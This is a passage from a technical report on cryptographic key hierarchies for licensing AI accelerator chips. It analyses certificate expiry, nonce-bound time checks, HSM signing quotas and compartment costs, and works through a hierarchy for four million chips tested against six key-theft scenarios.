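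The proposal relies on expiry because revocation works only if someone notices the problem, the authority publishes the revocation, and each browser obtains it. By contrast, Wilson calls the enforcement of validity periods "incredibly reliable". A certificate also becomes less dependable with age, because it records what was true when the authority issued it. The new rules therefore also cut how long an authority can reuse a check of who controls a web address, from 398 days to 10. Checking a chip's location before each licence renewal follows the same principle.

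Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, already offers much shorter-lived certificates, which last 160 hours, or a little over six days. One reason, according to its *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, is that revocation is unreliable after a key theft.

For AI chips, short certificates suit any key that an outside verifier checks, such as the key for reference measurements. The smuggler doesn't control the verifier, which is a server with a reliable clock. Once the certificate expires, the server rejects new measurements signed with the stolen key.

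Each new certificate must cover a new key, since renewing the old key's certificate would also keep any stolen copy of that key usable. The operators can prepare 13 weekly certificates in one session each quarter, but all 13 private keys must exist by then. If the keys are together in one HSM, a thief who gets into it may be able to use or copy all 13. Keeping the later keys in devices that are switched off would reduce this risk.

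### A chip that does not know the date

Expiry is much harder to enforce on a chip that belongs to a smuggler. A chip with no clock can't check whether a certificate is out of date, and it can't rely on the owner's computer for the time because the owner can set that computer's clock to any date.

A clock inside the chip would help enforce time limits, but the owner has physical control of the chip. O'Gara and colleagues warn that attackers could slow the clock by changing the temperature or interfering with the power supply. The clock would also need a battery to keep time when the chip is switched off. If the battery failed, the chip would have to stop permanently or accept the time from an outside source.

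Signed messages from a time server are not enough to prove the current date to a chip, because the owner can record one and replay it years later. The chip could store the latest date it has received and reject any earlier one. But if the owner blocks every later message, a chip that last received the date 3 March will treat a certificate for the first week of March as current for the rest of its life. The Update Framework's timestamp role has the same weakness on a device without a trustworthy clock.

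The way out is to tie the time to a nonce from the chip. The following procedure is original reasoning based on Petrie's nonces, not a published design:

1. The chip generates a random nonce.
2. The owner sends the nonce to the licence server and to a separate time server.
3. The licence server returns a signed licence that contains the nonce, along with its own certificate. The time server returns a signed message with the nonce and the current time.
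4. The chip verifies all the signatures and checks that both replies contain its nonce.
5. It accepts the licence only if the stated time is within the certificate's dates.

An old time message fails because it contains the wrong nonce. To use an expired licence-signing key, a thief would also need the time server's key, so the two keys should belong to different organisations or at least be on separate networks.

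Birgisson and colleagues describe something similar for macaroons, a type of credential. The issuer can require fresh proof from another service, such as a check of network time, before a macaroon works.

The time server can be simple. It doesn't need to check who owns a chip or whether the chip is lawful, because giving a smuggler the correct time does no harm. But if it fails, no chip can accept a new licence. Designers could use three time servers and require matching replies from any two. The system would then tolerate one broken server or one stolen time key.

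An owner might delay the replies. A smuggler who obtained both replies in the last minutes before the certificate expired could hold them until June, and the chip would then accept them. This gives each chip at most one extra licence, because the next request needs a new nonce. The chip can limit this further by discarding a nonce after a set number of clock cycles.

The chip should also avoid storing the date permanently. Otherwise a saboteur with stolen time keys could tell it that the year is 2040, and it would reject every genuine certificate until then.

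### A seven-day certificate with one-day licences

An example shows how much damage this could prevent. Suppose a compartment of 100,000 chips includes 5,000 that smugglers control. The licence-signing key's certificate is valid from the start of Monday 1 March 2027 to the end of Sunday 7 March, and each licence resets the meter to one day. A thief copies the key at noon on Wednesday and gives the copy to the smugglers, and nobody notices.

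If the chips can't check the date, forged licences keep working until the hardware wears out. Over five years, the smugglers get about 9.1 million chip-days of computing.

If the chips require a fresh time message, forged licences work for the four and a half days left in the week. A licence loaded just before midnight on Sunday provides one more day. The smugglers get at most five and a half days of use from each chip, or 27,500 chip-days in all. This is about 1/330 of what they would get without the check.

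A theft at the start of the week is the worst case, allowing eight days in total per chip. A theft at a random time allows four and a half days on average. Lawful chips keep running throughout because the authorizer was already due to replace the key on Monday.

Expiry gives little protection against an intruder who remains in the signing service and can copy each week's new key, because they will always have one that works. Each theft is another chance to detect the intruder, but the authorizer still has to find out how they are copying the keys.

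The certificate also limits the usefulness of licences that an intruder signs in advance without copying the key, because a licence dated for April would need a signer whose certificate is valid in April. This would give counter-based chips some of the protection of nonces, though they would still need a nonce for the time message.

### Signing quotas

An HSM can also limit how many times it uses a key. *Object Usage Count*, from the security company Thales, describes two settings on the company's HSMs, one for the number of operations a key has performed and one for the maximum allowed. Once the key reaches the maximum, the HSM returns an error instead of a signature. According to Thales' *Key management* guide, operators can also set start and end dates for a private key.

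In the example, 100,000 chips with one-day licences need 700,000 signatures a week. The authorizer might set a quota of 770,000 to allow for restarts and failed requests. An intruder who wants to stay hidden can then take about 70,000 signatures, because taking more would leave lawful owners without licences before the end of the week.

An intruder who doesn't mind discovery could take all 770,000 authorizations on Monday morning. This would give each of the 5,000 smuggled chips 154 days of computing if the chips were counter-based and did not check the date. It would also halt the lawful chips within about a day. Using a new key each day, with a quota of 110,000, would reduce the smugglers' gain to 22 days per chip, but the intruder could still use up the quota as sabotage.

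A quota limits the number of signatures but not what each one permits. A licence for a million days uses up one signature, the same as a licence for one day, which is another reason for the chip to enforce a maximum allowance. The quota also doesn't limit the use of a key copied out of the HSM, because the count stays in the HSM.

Signatures are harder to count across several HSMs. Entrust's *Key Use Counting* says the feature does not work when its HSMs are pooled. The guide gives no reason, but separate devices would need to update one shared total before each signature. An authorizer with four HSMs could instead give each one a quarter of the quota. If one HSM failed, the other three would need larger quotas to keep every lawful chip running.

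Chips can't enforce a quota for the whole fleet, because each one receives only its own licences. Suppose a key may sign at most 100,000 licences a day. A thief with the key could sign a million, one for each of a million chips, and no chip would receive more than one. Numbering the licences would not help, since the thief could put the same number on all of them. To detect the excess, the chips would have to share records of the licences they received, and smugglers can easily prevent their chips from doing so.

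Each chip can enforce limits that it can check on its own, such as its maximum allowance or the range of device IDs in the signer's certificate. If that range covers 100,000 IDs, a stolen key can license at most 100,000 chips, even though the chips keep no shared count. A fuse counter can also limit how many licences a chip accepts in its lifetime, but any limit that meets a lawful owner's needs will also allow enough licences for most smugglers.

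### Shorter lifetimes make outages worse

Short-lived licences also leave less time to repair the licence service if it fails. Suppose every chip renews a one-day licence when half a day remains. If the service goes down, the first chips halt after 12 hours and the last after 24. With eight-day licences renewed at the halfway point, the first chips halt after four days. The authorizer would also sign far fewer licences.

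Petrie suggests making licences valid for long enough, such as a few days, for communication to be restored by another route. The authorizer could send licences over a satellite link or have someone carry them to the data centre on a storage device.

Smugglers also benefit from the extra time. In the example, if licences lasted eight days instead of one, the most computing time a copied key could provide per chip would rise from eight days to 15.

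In both of Petrie's designs, a chip loses its remaining allowance when it loses power, so a longer licence does not help a chip that restarts. After a power cut, a data centre would need new licences for all its chips at once. It could keep a spare licence for each chip if the design used counters, but not if it used nonces. With nonces, a power cut during an outage of the licence service would leave the chips idle until the service returned. A battery that preserved the meter would help, but the designer would have to protect the battery from the owner.

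An authorizer could issue licences of up to eight days for chips in data centres that it inspects often, and up to one day for other chips. It would need a separate signing key for each group, with a certificate that limits which chips the key can license and for how long. If one key could sign both kinds of licence, a thief who copied it could issue eight-day licences for all the chips.

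## What many keys cost to run, and how many are worth having

An authorizer with 40 licence-signing keys has to create, guard, back up, renew and retire 40 keys instead of one. Software can do nearly all of the work that depends on the number of chips. The rest depends on the number of compartments and needs trustworthy people, who are much harder to add than servers. O'Gara and colleagues call cost and operational impact important considerations for every on-chip mechanism they discuss. But nobody has run a licensing scheme for AI chips at this scale, so any estimate of its cost is partly guesswork.

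| Task | What it involves | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Factory provisioning | Installing each chip's device key and its compartment's public key, then checking both | Chips |
| Licensing | Signing and delivering licences | Chips |
| Status checks | Telling verifiers whether a certificate is still valid | Chips, plus a signing key for each status service |
| Inventory | Recording which keys each chip accepts and who holds the private halves | Chips and compartments |
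| HSMs and backups | Buying, updating and replacing the devices at two or more sites | Compartments |
| Signing ceremonies | Meetings where keyholders use an offline key in front of witnesses | Compartments |
| Staff roles | Finding administrators and keyholders who do not serve other compartments | Compartments |
| Audits and recovery drills | Testing that the controls work and that people can restore a backup | Compartments |

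If each batch of chips has its own key, the number of compartments also grows over time. A maker that starts a new batch every month and supports its chips for six years will have 72 keys in service at once, because it can't retire a key that lawful chips still need. Richardson notes that a device may stay in a warehouse for decades before anyone uses it, and that outsiders must be able to check its identity certificate throughout its expected life.

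Separate keys can also require separate inventories. Richardson points out that a supplier who installs identities for several clients has to keep stock for each. A chipmaker that installed regional keys early in production could run out of European chips while otherwise identical Asian ones sat unsold. Burning the keys into fuses just before shipment avoids this problem.

### Work that software can absorb

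Software can do much of the per-chip work. The non-profit certificate authority Let's Encrypt issues six to ten million certificates a day, or about 70 to 115 a second, according to its *How We Built a Data Warehouse Using ClickHouse* (2026). Issuing one-day licences to 4 million chips would take about 46 signatures a second.

Let's Encrypt is run by a small organisation, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG). ISRG (2025) reported that Let's Encrypt served 762 million websites. ISRG listed 25 staff for all its projects, 15 of them engineers. This record shows that a small team can issue millions of certificates, but not that the same team could guard hundreds of keys separately, because Let's Encrypt signs its certificates with only a handful of intermediate keys.

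The US Security Credential Management System (SCMS), meant to let vehicles sign the safety messages they send one another, is designed for an even larger scale. Each car would get about 20 certificates a week, so that nobody could track it by a single certificate. At that rate, 300 million cars would need about 312 billion certificates a year, or nearly 10,000 a second. These are planning figures, and actual use is far smaller. The design divides the work among several organisations so that no single one can link a car to its certificates.

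Keeping records is also manageable. Let's Encrypt bought three servers with about 100 terabytes of storage each. They hold 100 days of logs as well as structured records of the certificates it has issued, and are about 14% full. Finding the certificates affected by an incident used to take an engineer hours, but staff can now narrow the search in minutes. After a theft, an authorizer would need to do the same kind of search to list every chip that accepts the stolen key.

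Status checks are a heavier load, but still an ordinary one. At the start of 2025, Let's Encrypt was answering about 50,000 requests a second from software checking whether certificates were still valid. It closed the service that August because the requests revealed which websites people were visiting, and ISRG, which runs Let's Encrypt, saw no major problems as a result. A status service for chips would similarly reveal to its operator who was checking which chip.

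The sample answer in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* is valid for one day. If verifiers needed a new answer each day for each of 4 million chips, the status service would have to sign about 46 a second. The signing key also needs a certificate, which in NVIDIA's sample was valid from 31 October 2023 to 31 October 2026. If each of 40 compartments had a status service with a three-year certificate, one would expire every 27 days on average, and operators could easily forget to renew it on time, though renewal is easy to automate.

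### Signing for a billion security blocks

The signing load is much greater if every part of a chip needs its own licence. With Petrie's 1,000 security blocks per chip and two licences a day for each block, a million chips need 2 billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. One licence per chip per day would need only about 12 signatures a second.

Existing equipment can handle even the larger figure. Thales advertises more than 20,000 elliptic-curve operations a second for its fastest network HSMs, so two could handle the load, with others as spares. Four million chips would need five HSMs. Dividing this load among 40 compartments would leave each compartment's HSMs mostly idle, and the authorizer would be buying most of them for separation and backup.

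A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, lets one signature serve many blocks. Petrie's paper does not propose one, but it would fit the design. With four blocks, the tree looks like this:

```
               root
          /            \
       h12              h34
      /    \           /    \
    h1      h2       h3      h4
```

Each value in the bottom row is the hash of one block's nonce, and each value above is the hash of the two below it. The authorizer signs only the root. Block 3 receives the signature together with h4 and h12. It hashes its own nonce to get h3, hashes h3 and h4 together to get h34, and hashes h12 and h34 together to get the root. If the signature is valid for that root, the block has verified that the authorizer approved a set of nonces that includes its own.

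A tree for 1,000 blocks has ten levels, so each block needs ten hashes, or 320 bytes, in addition to the signature. The million chips would then need 2 million signatures a day, or about 23 a second, instead of 2 billion a day.

The chip's own microcontroller can build the tree, since it already collects the nonces. It then sends out only the 32-byte root instead of roughly 10 kilobytes of nonces, which should ease the worry that someone could hide stolen data in the request. The authorizer signs the root together with the allowance, so the owner can't change the amount. The microcontroller doesn't need to be trustworthy, because a wrong hash only makes the check fail.

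An authorizer who sees only a root can't tell how many nonces it covers. An owner could collect nonces from 1,000 chips, build a tree of 20 levels and license all the chips with one signature. An intruder in the signing service could do the same, so a quota on signatures would barely limit the damage. The blocks should therefore reject any licence that comes with more than ten hashes. One signature could then cover at most 1,024 blocks, about as many as one chip contains.

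Hash trees become more attractive with post-quantum signatures because those signatures are large. A signature from the middle-strength version of ML-DSA takes about 3,300 bytes, so a chip that needed 1,000 separate signatures would download about 3.3 megabytes for each round of licences. With a tree, it would download only one signature. Let's Encrypt is preparing for a similar method called Merkle Tree Certificates, and ISRG, the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt, has received €1 million from Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency for its post-quantum work.

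### Work that needs people

In a signing ceremony, several keyholders follow a script to unlock an offline key, use it and lock it away again, while witnesses record each step. If 40 compartments each hold one ceremony a quarter, the authorizer has to arrange 160 a year, or about three a week. If each ceremony takes five people half a day, the total is 400 working days a year, nearly two full-time jobs.

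Richardson warns that inconvenient access to a key may lead technical staff to build workarounds to get their jobs done faster. The obvious workaround is to hold all 40 ceremonies on the same afternoon, in the same room and with the same keyholders. This saves most of the cost, but one dishonest team or compromised computer could then expose every compartment.

Backups need keyholders too. A common method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, splits a key into pieces so that any three of five, for example, can rebuild it. The owner picks a random curve

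y = key + ax + bx<sup>2</sup>

and gives each keyholder one point on it. Three points determine the curve, and its value at x = 0 is the key. Two points reveal nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is a curve that passes through both. Real systems do this with whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime.

If each of the five keyholders has an independent 1% chance of being bribed or coerced in a year, the chance that a thief gets three of them is about 1 in 100,000. If each has a 10% chance of being unreachable on a given day, the owner could not rebuild the key on about 0.9% of days. Richardson suggests spreading keyholders over several continents, with enough on each to recover the key, so that an earthquake or a travel ban does not block recovery. This helps the owner, but it also means a thief can find enough keyholders on a single continent.

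Forty compartments with five keyholders each need 200 people if nobody serves in more than one. All 200 have to be trustworthy, stay for years and be replaced when they leave. If the same five people instead hold pieces of all 40 keys, any three of them can rebuild every key.

Recovery drills find problems that a written plan misses. Richardson asks how staff would unlock the backup site after a disaster cut off power and communications at the main one. People also forget passwords, fall ill and die. Keyholders for the internet's DNSSEC root key, which protects the system that looks up web addresses, once had to have a vault drilled open because it would not unlock. The drilling took time and left obvious damage, which is an advantage of a vault because a thief can't break in quietly.

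Somebody also has to keep an accurate list of the keys. NIST, the US standards agency, said the fifth revision of its general guidance, *Recommendation for Key Management*, put more emphasis on protecting the information recorded about each key, and discussed inventories and access control. For a governance key, that information includes which chips accept it, what it may sign and when its certificate expires. An intruder who can change the record could send a compartment's licences to the wrong chips without access to the key itself.

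Barker and Barker (2025) drafted the sixth revision, which was open for comment until February 2026. According to NIST (2025), the draft adds a section on storing keys and covers the new post-quantum algorithms.

The move to post-quantum algorithms will make the inventory more urgent. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), published in October 2026, is NIST's final plan for the change. On 2 December the NSA (2026) told operators of national security systems to list everything that depends on public-key algorithms, including firmware checks, and to plan to replace hardware where necessary. An authorizer with 40 keys has to make the change 40 times, with new key pairs, certificates and backups each time.

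A rough budget for one compartment might look like this:

| Item | Illustrative yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Staff equivalent to three full-time jobs | $600,000 |
| Four HSMs, at two sites | $120,000 |
| Independent audit | $150,000 |
| Ceremonies, travel and a recovery drill | $130,000 |
| Total | $1,000,000 |

More than half of this cost is for staff. Sharing a team between compartments would make each one cheaper but weaken the separation the authorizer is paying for.

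### Lost keys and misassigned chips

Every additional key is another one that somebody can lose. Richardson expects that if the owner of a firmware-signing key loses it, the maker will probably have to recall every product that relies on that key. Losing every copy of a hardwired licence-signing key would halt its whole compartment for good.

Suppose each key has a 0.5% chance a year of becoming temporarily unusable. With one key, the authorizer would expect a failure about once in 200 years, and it would affect all 4 million chips. With 40 keys, the chance that at least one fails in a given year is 18%, and each failure affects 100,000 chips. As with theft, splitting the chips among more keys doesn't change the average number affected per year. But each key may be more likely to fail if the same staff have to look after more of them.

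In March 2018, Oculus Rift virtual-reality headsets stopped working around the world because Oculus had let the certificate for part of their software expire. The expired certificate also blocked the normal update system, so owners had to download and install the repair themselves. An AI chip could fail in the same way if it needed a valid licence to download the certificate that made its next licence valid.

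Large mistakes also happen at well-run authorities. In January 2022 Let's Encrypt had to revoke about two million certificates because of an error in how it checked applicants. On 8 May 2026 it stopped issuing certificates while it investigated a potential incident, according to Pingoru's *Let's Encrypt Outage History*. The short pause did little harm to websites whose certificates last 90 days, but a similar pause could halt chips on one-day licences.

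The 2022 error led Let's Encrypt to develop a safeguard that is now an internet standard. It lets a certificate authority tell a website's software to renew its certificate before the authority revokes the old one. A chip authorizer could likewise send lawful owners a new certificate and licence, wait for their chips to confirm them, and only then withdraw the old key. If the old key has been stolen, though, the thief can keep using it during the wait.

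Misassigned keys are harder to notice. If the factory burns the wrong public-key hash into one chip in 10,000, a fleet of 4 million will contain 400 such chips. If the hash belongs to another compartment, the authorizer can read it and correct the register. If the hash is corrupt, no private key matches it, and no licence will work on that chip. A wrong setting on the production line could affect a whole day's output, and PKfail showed how long manufacturers can overlook test keys in products they ship.

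To catch these errors, the factory can load a short licence, signed by the compartment's real key, into each finished chip and confirm the chip runs. It should also load a licence from another compartment and confirm the chip refuses it. A machine can do both tests, so they add to the cost per chip but not per compartment.

### The best number of compartments

A simple model can weigh the cost of more compartments against the protection they provide. Let G be the number of equal compartments, p the yearly chance that someone steals a given key, c the yearly cost of running one compartment, and H the harm if a single theft exposes every chip. Suppose again that harm grows with the square of the number of chips exposed, so that each theft does H/G<sup>2</sup> of harm. With pG thefts a year on average, the expected harm is pG × H/G<sup>2</sup> = pH/G. Adding the running cost gives

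yearly cost = pH/G + cG

The first term shrinks as G grows, and the second increases. The total is lowest where one more compartment would cost as much as it saves. That happens when pH/G<sup>2</sup> = c, so the best number is

G = √(pH/c)

With p = 1%, H = $400 billion and c = $1 million, this comes to about 63. All three inputs are illustrative.

| Compartments | Expected harm from theft per year | Running cost per year | Total |
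|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4,000 million | $1 million | $4,001 million |
| 10 | $400 million | $10 million | $410 million |
| 40 | $100 million | $40 million | $140 million |
| 63 | $63 million | $63 million | $126 million |
| 100 | $40 million | $100 million | $140 million |
| 400 | $10 million | $400 million | $410 million |

The total cost changes little near the minimum, which is at 63 compartments. Using 40 or 100 would cost only about 11% more, so the authorizer can choose a number that suits its staff or the boundaries between regions. Going from one compartment to ten saves far more than any later increase. For a fleet of 4 million chips, 63 compartments cost about $16 per chip a year, which is tiny compared with the $30,000 price of an accelerator.

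Because the formula takes a square root, a large error in one input has a smaller effect on the answer:

| Input changed | Best number of compartments |
|---|---|
| None | 63 |
| Chance of theft is 5% | 141 |
| Chance of theft is 0.1% | 20 |
| Harm is $4 trillion | 200 |
| Harm is $40 billion | 20 |
| Compartment costs $100,000 | 200 |
| Compartment costs $10 million | 20 |

The assumption about how harm grows matters more. If harm is proportional to the number of chips, the expected harm is pH for any G, so a single key is cheapest. If harm grows with the number of chips to the power 1.5, the best number of compartments is about 159, which is more than if harm grows with the square. Expected harm then falls more slowly as compartments are added, so it takes more of them to reach the point where another isn't worth its cost.

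The risk of losing keys can lower the best number of compartments. Suppose each extra compartment adds slightly to the staff's workload and raises every key's yearly chance of permanent loss by one in a million. If the fleet is worth $120 billion, this adds $120,000 to the yearly cost of each compartment, and the best number falls from 63 to 60. If the increase is one in 100,000, the best number falls to 43.

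### When thefts are not separate

The formula counts the harm from each theft separately, but one buyer may acquire several stolen keys. If all the keys stolen in a year go to the same buyer, the expected harm rises by about p<sup>2</sup>H, or $40 million a year. Adding compartments does not reduce this amount, and it grows over time if smuggled chips keep accepting the stolen keys indefinitely.

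Common causes weaken the result much more. If they account for a share b of each key's theft risk, the yearly cost is

bpH + (1 − b)pH/G + cG

With b = 10%, the best number of compartments is 60, almost the same as before, but the total rises from $126 million to $520 million. The first term, which does not depend on G, makes up $400 million of the new total. Doubling the compartments to 120 would raise the total by $30 million, while halving b would lower it by nearly $200 million.

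An authorizer with limited money should therefore be wary of saving on separate staff. Suppose one shared team cuts the cost of a compartment from $1 million to $300,000 but leaves b at 10%. The best number of compartments rises to about 110, and the total is $466 million. If separate teams keep the cost at $1 million but reduce b to 5%, the best number is about 62 and the total is lower, at $323 million.

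## A worked hierarchy for four million accelerators, tested against six thefts

A regulator licensing 4 million accelerators could combine separate powers, compartments and short-lived keys in one hierarchy. The design below is an example with illustrative numbers, not a published standard.

The hierarchy has 40 compartments of 100,000 chips each. Each compartment is a range of device IDs that the factory writes permanently into the chips. Nobody can move a chip to another compartment, so there is no assignment key to steal. As in the earlier examples, smugglers hold 5% of the chips in every compartment, or 200,000 in all, and each chip has five years of use left.

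### The keys

| Key | Number | Location | What it may sign | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware root | 1 | Chipmaker's vault, offline | Certificates for firmware-signing keys | Life of the chips |
| Firmware-signing key | 1 | Chipmaker's HSM, offline | Firmware releases | Two years, after which updated chips reject it |
| Licence root | 1 | Regulator's vault, offline | Certificates for compartment intermediates | Life of the chips |
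| Compartment intermediate | 40 | Offline, each with its own keyholders | Certificates for its compartment's licence-signing keys | One year |
| Licence-signing key | 40 | Online HSMs, one licence service per compartment | One-day licences for 100,000 device IDs | One week |
| Identity root | 1 | Chipmaker's vault, offline | Certificates for factory keys | Life of the chips |
| Factory key | 4 | One at each factory | Certificates for new chips | One year |
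| Device key | 4 million | Generated and kept inside each chip | Replies to identity and location checks | Life of the chip |
| Reference-measurement key | 1 | Regulator, offline | The list of approved firmware | One year |
| Time root | 1 | Another organisation's vault, offline | Certificates for time keys | Life of the chips |
| Time key | 1 | That organisation's server, online | The current time, with a chip's nonce | One week |

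Apart from the device keys, 91 keys are in service at any moment. Fuses in each chip hold a hash of the firmware root's public key. The signed firmware contains the public keys of the licence root and the time root, so an update can replace them. The regulator keeps a register of every chip's public key.

Each chip gets a new licence once a day:

1. The chip generates a nonce, and its owner sends the nonce to the compartment's licence service and to the time service.
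2. The licence service checks the chip's identity and location, then signs a licence that contains the nonce.
3. The time service signs the current time together with the nonce.
4. The chip verifies both replies and their certificates. It checks that the signed time falls within the dates of every certificate, and that its own device ID is in the range the licence certificates allow.
5. The chip sets its meter to exactly one day.

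Every licence sets the meter to the same amount, so a smuggler can't build up a large allowance and a saboteur can't shorten an allowance by loading a licence.

The chips keep no list of revoked licence keys, because smugglers would never load one. A stolen licence-signing key or intermediate key therefore works until its certificate expires.

The daily exchange is inconvenient for data centres with no internet connection, whose staff would have to carry nonces out and replies back.

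### Published systems with a similar structure

Nobody appears to have published a complete key hierarchy for licensing AI chips. Petrie recommends several signers and different keys for different batches. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) names licence forgery as a major risk and calls for secure key management. Neither specifies a full set of keys. NVIDIA's four-level hierarchy covers only identity.

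The closest system in wide use is prepaid electricity metering. About 70 million meters worldwide follow the Standard Transfer Specification (STS), according to Creamer Media's *Eskom reports initial success in avoiding prepaid meter catastrophe* (2023). A customer buys a 20-digit token and types it into the meter, which checks the token and supplies the electricity paid for. As with a smuggled chip, the person who would gain from a forged token physically controls the device.

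STS divides the meters into supply groups, which work like compartments. According to the STS Association's *Key Management Centre (KMC)*, a central office generates a vending key for each group, and the group's operator authorizes a particular security module, a kind of HSM, to use it. The module enforces limits on each key, which the STS Association's *Definitions* page lists as a date after which the module stops using the key, a maximum amount of credit and the types of token the module may create. In a sample file from May 2016, the module could use the keys for about four months.

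Keys higher in the hierarchy are also stronger. A presentation by Davel (2016) lists strengths of 128 bits for the key in a meter, 160 for the vending key and 192 for the keys that protect vending keys in transit to the module.

Eskom's *Methodology of Supply Group Design* explains how South Africa's state electricity company chooses the size of a group. If someone stole a group's key, staff would have to visit every customer in the area to change the meters, so several small groups are safer than a few large ones. But more groups mean more kinds of meter in the storeroom, and it can be hard to ensure that installers fit the right one.

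Uptane, the update system for vehicles, uses time limits much as this design does. It recommends an offline root that needs signatures from, for example, five of eight administrators. Its Director repository signs files with online keys, and those files should expire in about a day.

### The six thefts

| Stolen key | Chips affected | What the thief gains | When the theft stops working | What lawful owners must do |
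|---|---|---|---|---|
| One device key | 1 | Replies to identity and location checks in that chip's name | Within a day after the regulator suspends the identity | Have that chip inspected and registered again |
| One licence-signing key | 100,000 | One-day licences for any chip in the compartment | At most 8 days after the theft | Nothing |
| One compartment intermediate | 100,000 | New licence-signing keys for the compartment | At most 366 days after the theft | Nothing |
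| The time key alone | 4 million | False times within one week, but no licences | Never, for times in that week | Nothing |
| Firmware-signing key | 4 million | Firmware with no licence check, or firmware that damages lawful users' work | When a chip installs an update that rejects the key; never on smuggled chips | Install the update |
| Licence root | 4 million | New intermediates for any compartment and any dates | When a chip installs firmware with a new licence root; never on smuggled chips | Install the update |

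**Device key.** As in the Malaysian example, a company could send a chip abroad and leave an impostor to respond in its place, but it would need to extract a separate key for each chip. The chip abroad would keep receiving genuine licences, and if nobody noticed, the fraud could last as long as the chip.

**Licence-signing key.** The regulator can keep using a stolen licence-signing key until its certificate expires. Withdrawing it early would halt the compartment's lawful chips within a day unless a replacement was ready, and would not affect the thief's copy. The regulator urgently needs to remove the intruder before the following week's key goes into service.

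In the AI chip design, an intruder can't stockpile licences for later, because each one has to contain a nonce that the chip has just generated. Eskom's prepaid electricity breach shows why this matters. In December 2024 the company disclosed that someone had used its online vending system to create illegal tokens in bulk, and it strongly suspected that some of its own staff had helped. MyBroadband's *Eskom prepaid electricity system breached* (2024) reported that some of the tokens were for meters that had already moved to new keys. Eskom could not estimate how many usable tokens were still in circulation. BusinessTech's *Eskom's massive prepaid blunder* (2025) reported that South Africa's Auditor General found a breakdown of controls that made it virtually impossible to determine the extent of the breach.

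A thief who steals a **compartment intermediate** key can certify new licence-signing keys every week, but the licence root's certificate fixes the range of device IDs and the end date. The regulator can replace the intermediate without hurrying, because the weekly keys already certified for the quarter will keep working. Three-month certificates would cut the longest exposure from 366 days to about 93, but staff would have to unlock the licence root four times a year instead of once.

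**Time key.** The time key works much like the one in Roughtime, an experimental internet protocol for obtaining the approximate time. *Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026) describes a server that signs each reply with a temporary key, which a long-term key has certified for a limited period. Clients reject any time outside that period, so a thief can't make a chip accept 2040 as the year, as they could if the time key had no such limit.

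However, Ladd and Dansarie warn that a stolen temporary key can still sign false times from its own period after that period ends. A thief with both the time key and one compartment's licence-signing key for the first week of March could keep telling the compartment's smuggled chips that it is still that week, and license them for as long as they work. Over five years, 5,000 chips would provide about 9.1 million chip-days.

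The time key should be short-lived too, so that a thief needs both keys from the same week. If it lasted a year, a thief could combine it with a licence-signing key from any week in that year. Roughtime's own defence is for clients to query at least three servers run by different parties.

A chip designer couldn't adopt Roughtime unchanged, because it supports only Ed25519, a 256-bit elliptic-curve algorithm. Ladd and Dansarie acknowledge that Ed25519 would not be secure against quantum computers, and Valsorda suspects that curves of this size are already weak.

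**Firmware-signing key and licence root.** The hierarchy does not limit the damage from either theft. An update prevents further misuse on lawful chips, including any that smugglers acquire later, as long as rollback protection stops them from reinstalling the old firmware. It has no effect on the 200,000 chips smugglers already have.

Eskom has also shown how long it can take to change the keys on a whole fleet. It began replacing its meters' keys in 2023 because a date counter in the tokens would run out on 24 November 2024. Eskom (2024) reported that about 5.5 million of its 7.25 million customers were using the new keys by that deadline. About 1.7 million others were "zero buyers", customers who had not been buying electricity. Data centres can update chips much faster than households can update meters, but the chip owners who most need to be made to update are like the zero buyers, because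 they never ask for a licence.

### Compared with one key for every licence

In a flat design, one online key signs every licence and the chips don't check the date. Anyone who copies that key can run all 200,000 smuggled chips for five years, or about 365 million chip-days. In the hierarchy, a stolen licence-signing key provides at most 40,000 chip-days, about 9,000 times less. The compartments account for a factor of 40 and the expiry dates for a factor of about 230.

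The average loss falls much less. The table assumes, for illustration, that each online licence-signing key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, and each offline key a 0.1% chance. The losses per theft are averages because a thief may take a weekly or yearly key at any point in its life.

| Stolen key | Thefts per year | Chip-days lost per theft | Chip-days lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
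| **Hierarchy** | | | |
| Licence-signing keys | 0.4 | 22,500 | 9,000 |
| Compartment intermediates | 0.04 | 920,000 | 37,000 |
| Licence root | 0.001 | 365 million | 365,000 |
| Firmware-signing key | 0.001 | 365 million | 365,000 |
| Total | | | 776,000 |
| **Flat design** | | | |
| Single licence-signing key | 0.01 | 365 million | 3,650,000 |
| Firmware-signing key | 0.001 | 365 million | 365,000 |
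| Total | | | 4,015,000 |

The hierarchy cuts the average loss to about a fifth, and 94% of the remaining loss comes from two keys that affect the whole fleet. Once the everyday keys are short-lived, the regulator gains more by protecting those two keys than by improving the 40 licence services.

The chipmaker could split firmware signing among 40 keys, one for each compartment. That would reduce the largest loss from one theft to 5,000 smuggled chips. But if each of the 40 keys had the same 0.1% risk, the average loss would stay at 365,000 chip-days a year. An intruder in the build system could also still get a backdoor into all 40 firmware versions.

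Requiring a second signature works better. If the regulator must also sign each firmware release, and a thief has an independent 0.1% chance a year of stealing its key, the chance of losing both keys in a year is one in a million. The average loss from stolen firmware keys then falls from 365,000 chip-days a year to 365. The regulator could protect the licence root the same way, by having a second root certify each intermediate.

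Together, the two changes cut the hierarchy's total from 776,000 chip-days a year to about 46,000. The extra work is modest because people use these keys only a few times a year. The result depends on the two signers being independent, and it covers only stolen keys, not backdoors added before signing.

### Chips with no trusted source of time

If chips can't check the date, a stolen licence-signing key works on the compartment's 5,000 smuggled chips until they wear out. The loss from one theft rises from at most 40,000 chip-days to 9.1 million. A stolen intermediate key does the same harm, even though its certificate is meant to expire after a year.

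With the same probabilities but no second signatures, the average loss rises to about 4.7 million chip-days a year. That is worse than the flat design, because the hierarchy has more keys to steal and none of them expires on a smuggled chip. The compartments still make each theft smaller, and the regulator may catch an intruder after the first theft, but replacing keys weekly no longer limits the damage. Weekly replacement can even increase the danger, because every old key that someone failed to destroy remains usable.

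Satellite signals are a poor substitute for a time service. Uptane advises against using GPS as a secure time source because attackers commonly fake its civilian signals.

The regulator could instead put the limits in the HSM, as STS does for prepaid meters. These limits don't apply to a copied key, so chips without trusted time depend much more on the quality of the HSMs and the handling of their backups.

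### 400 compartments instead of 40

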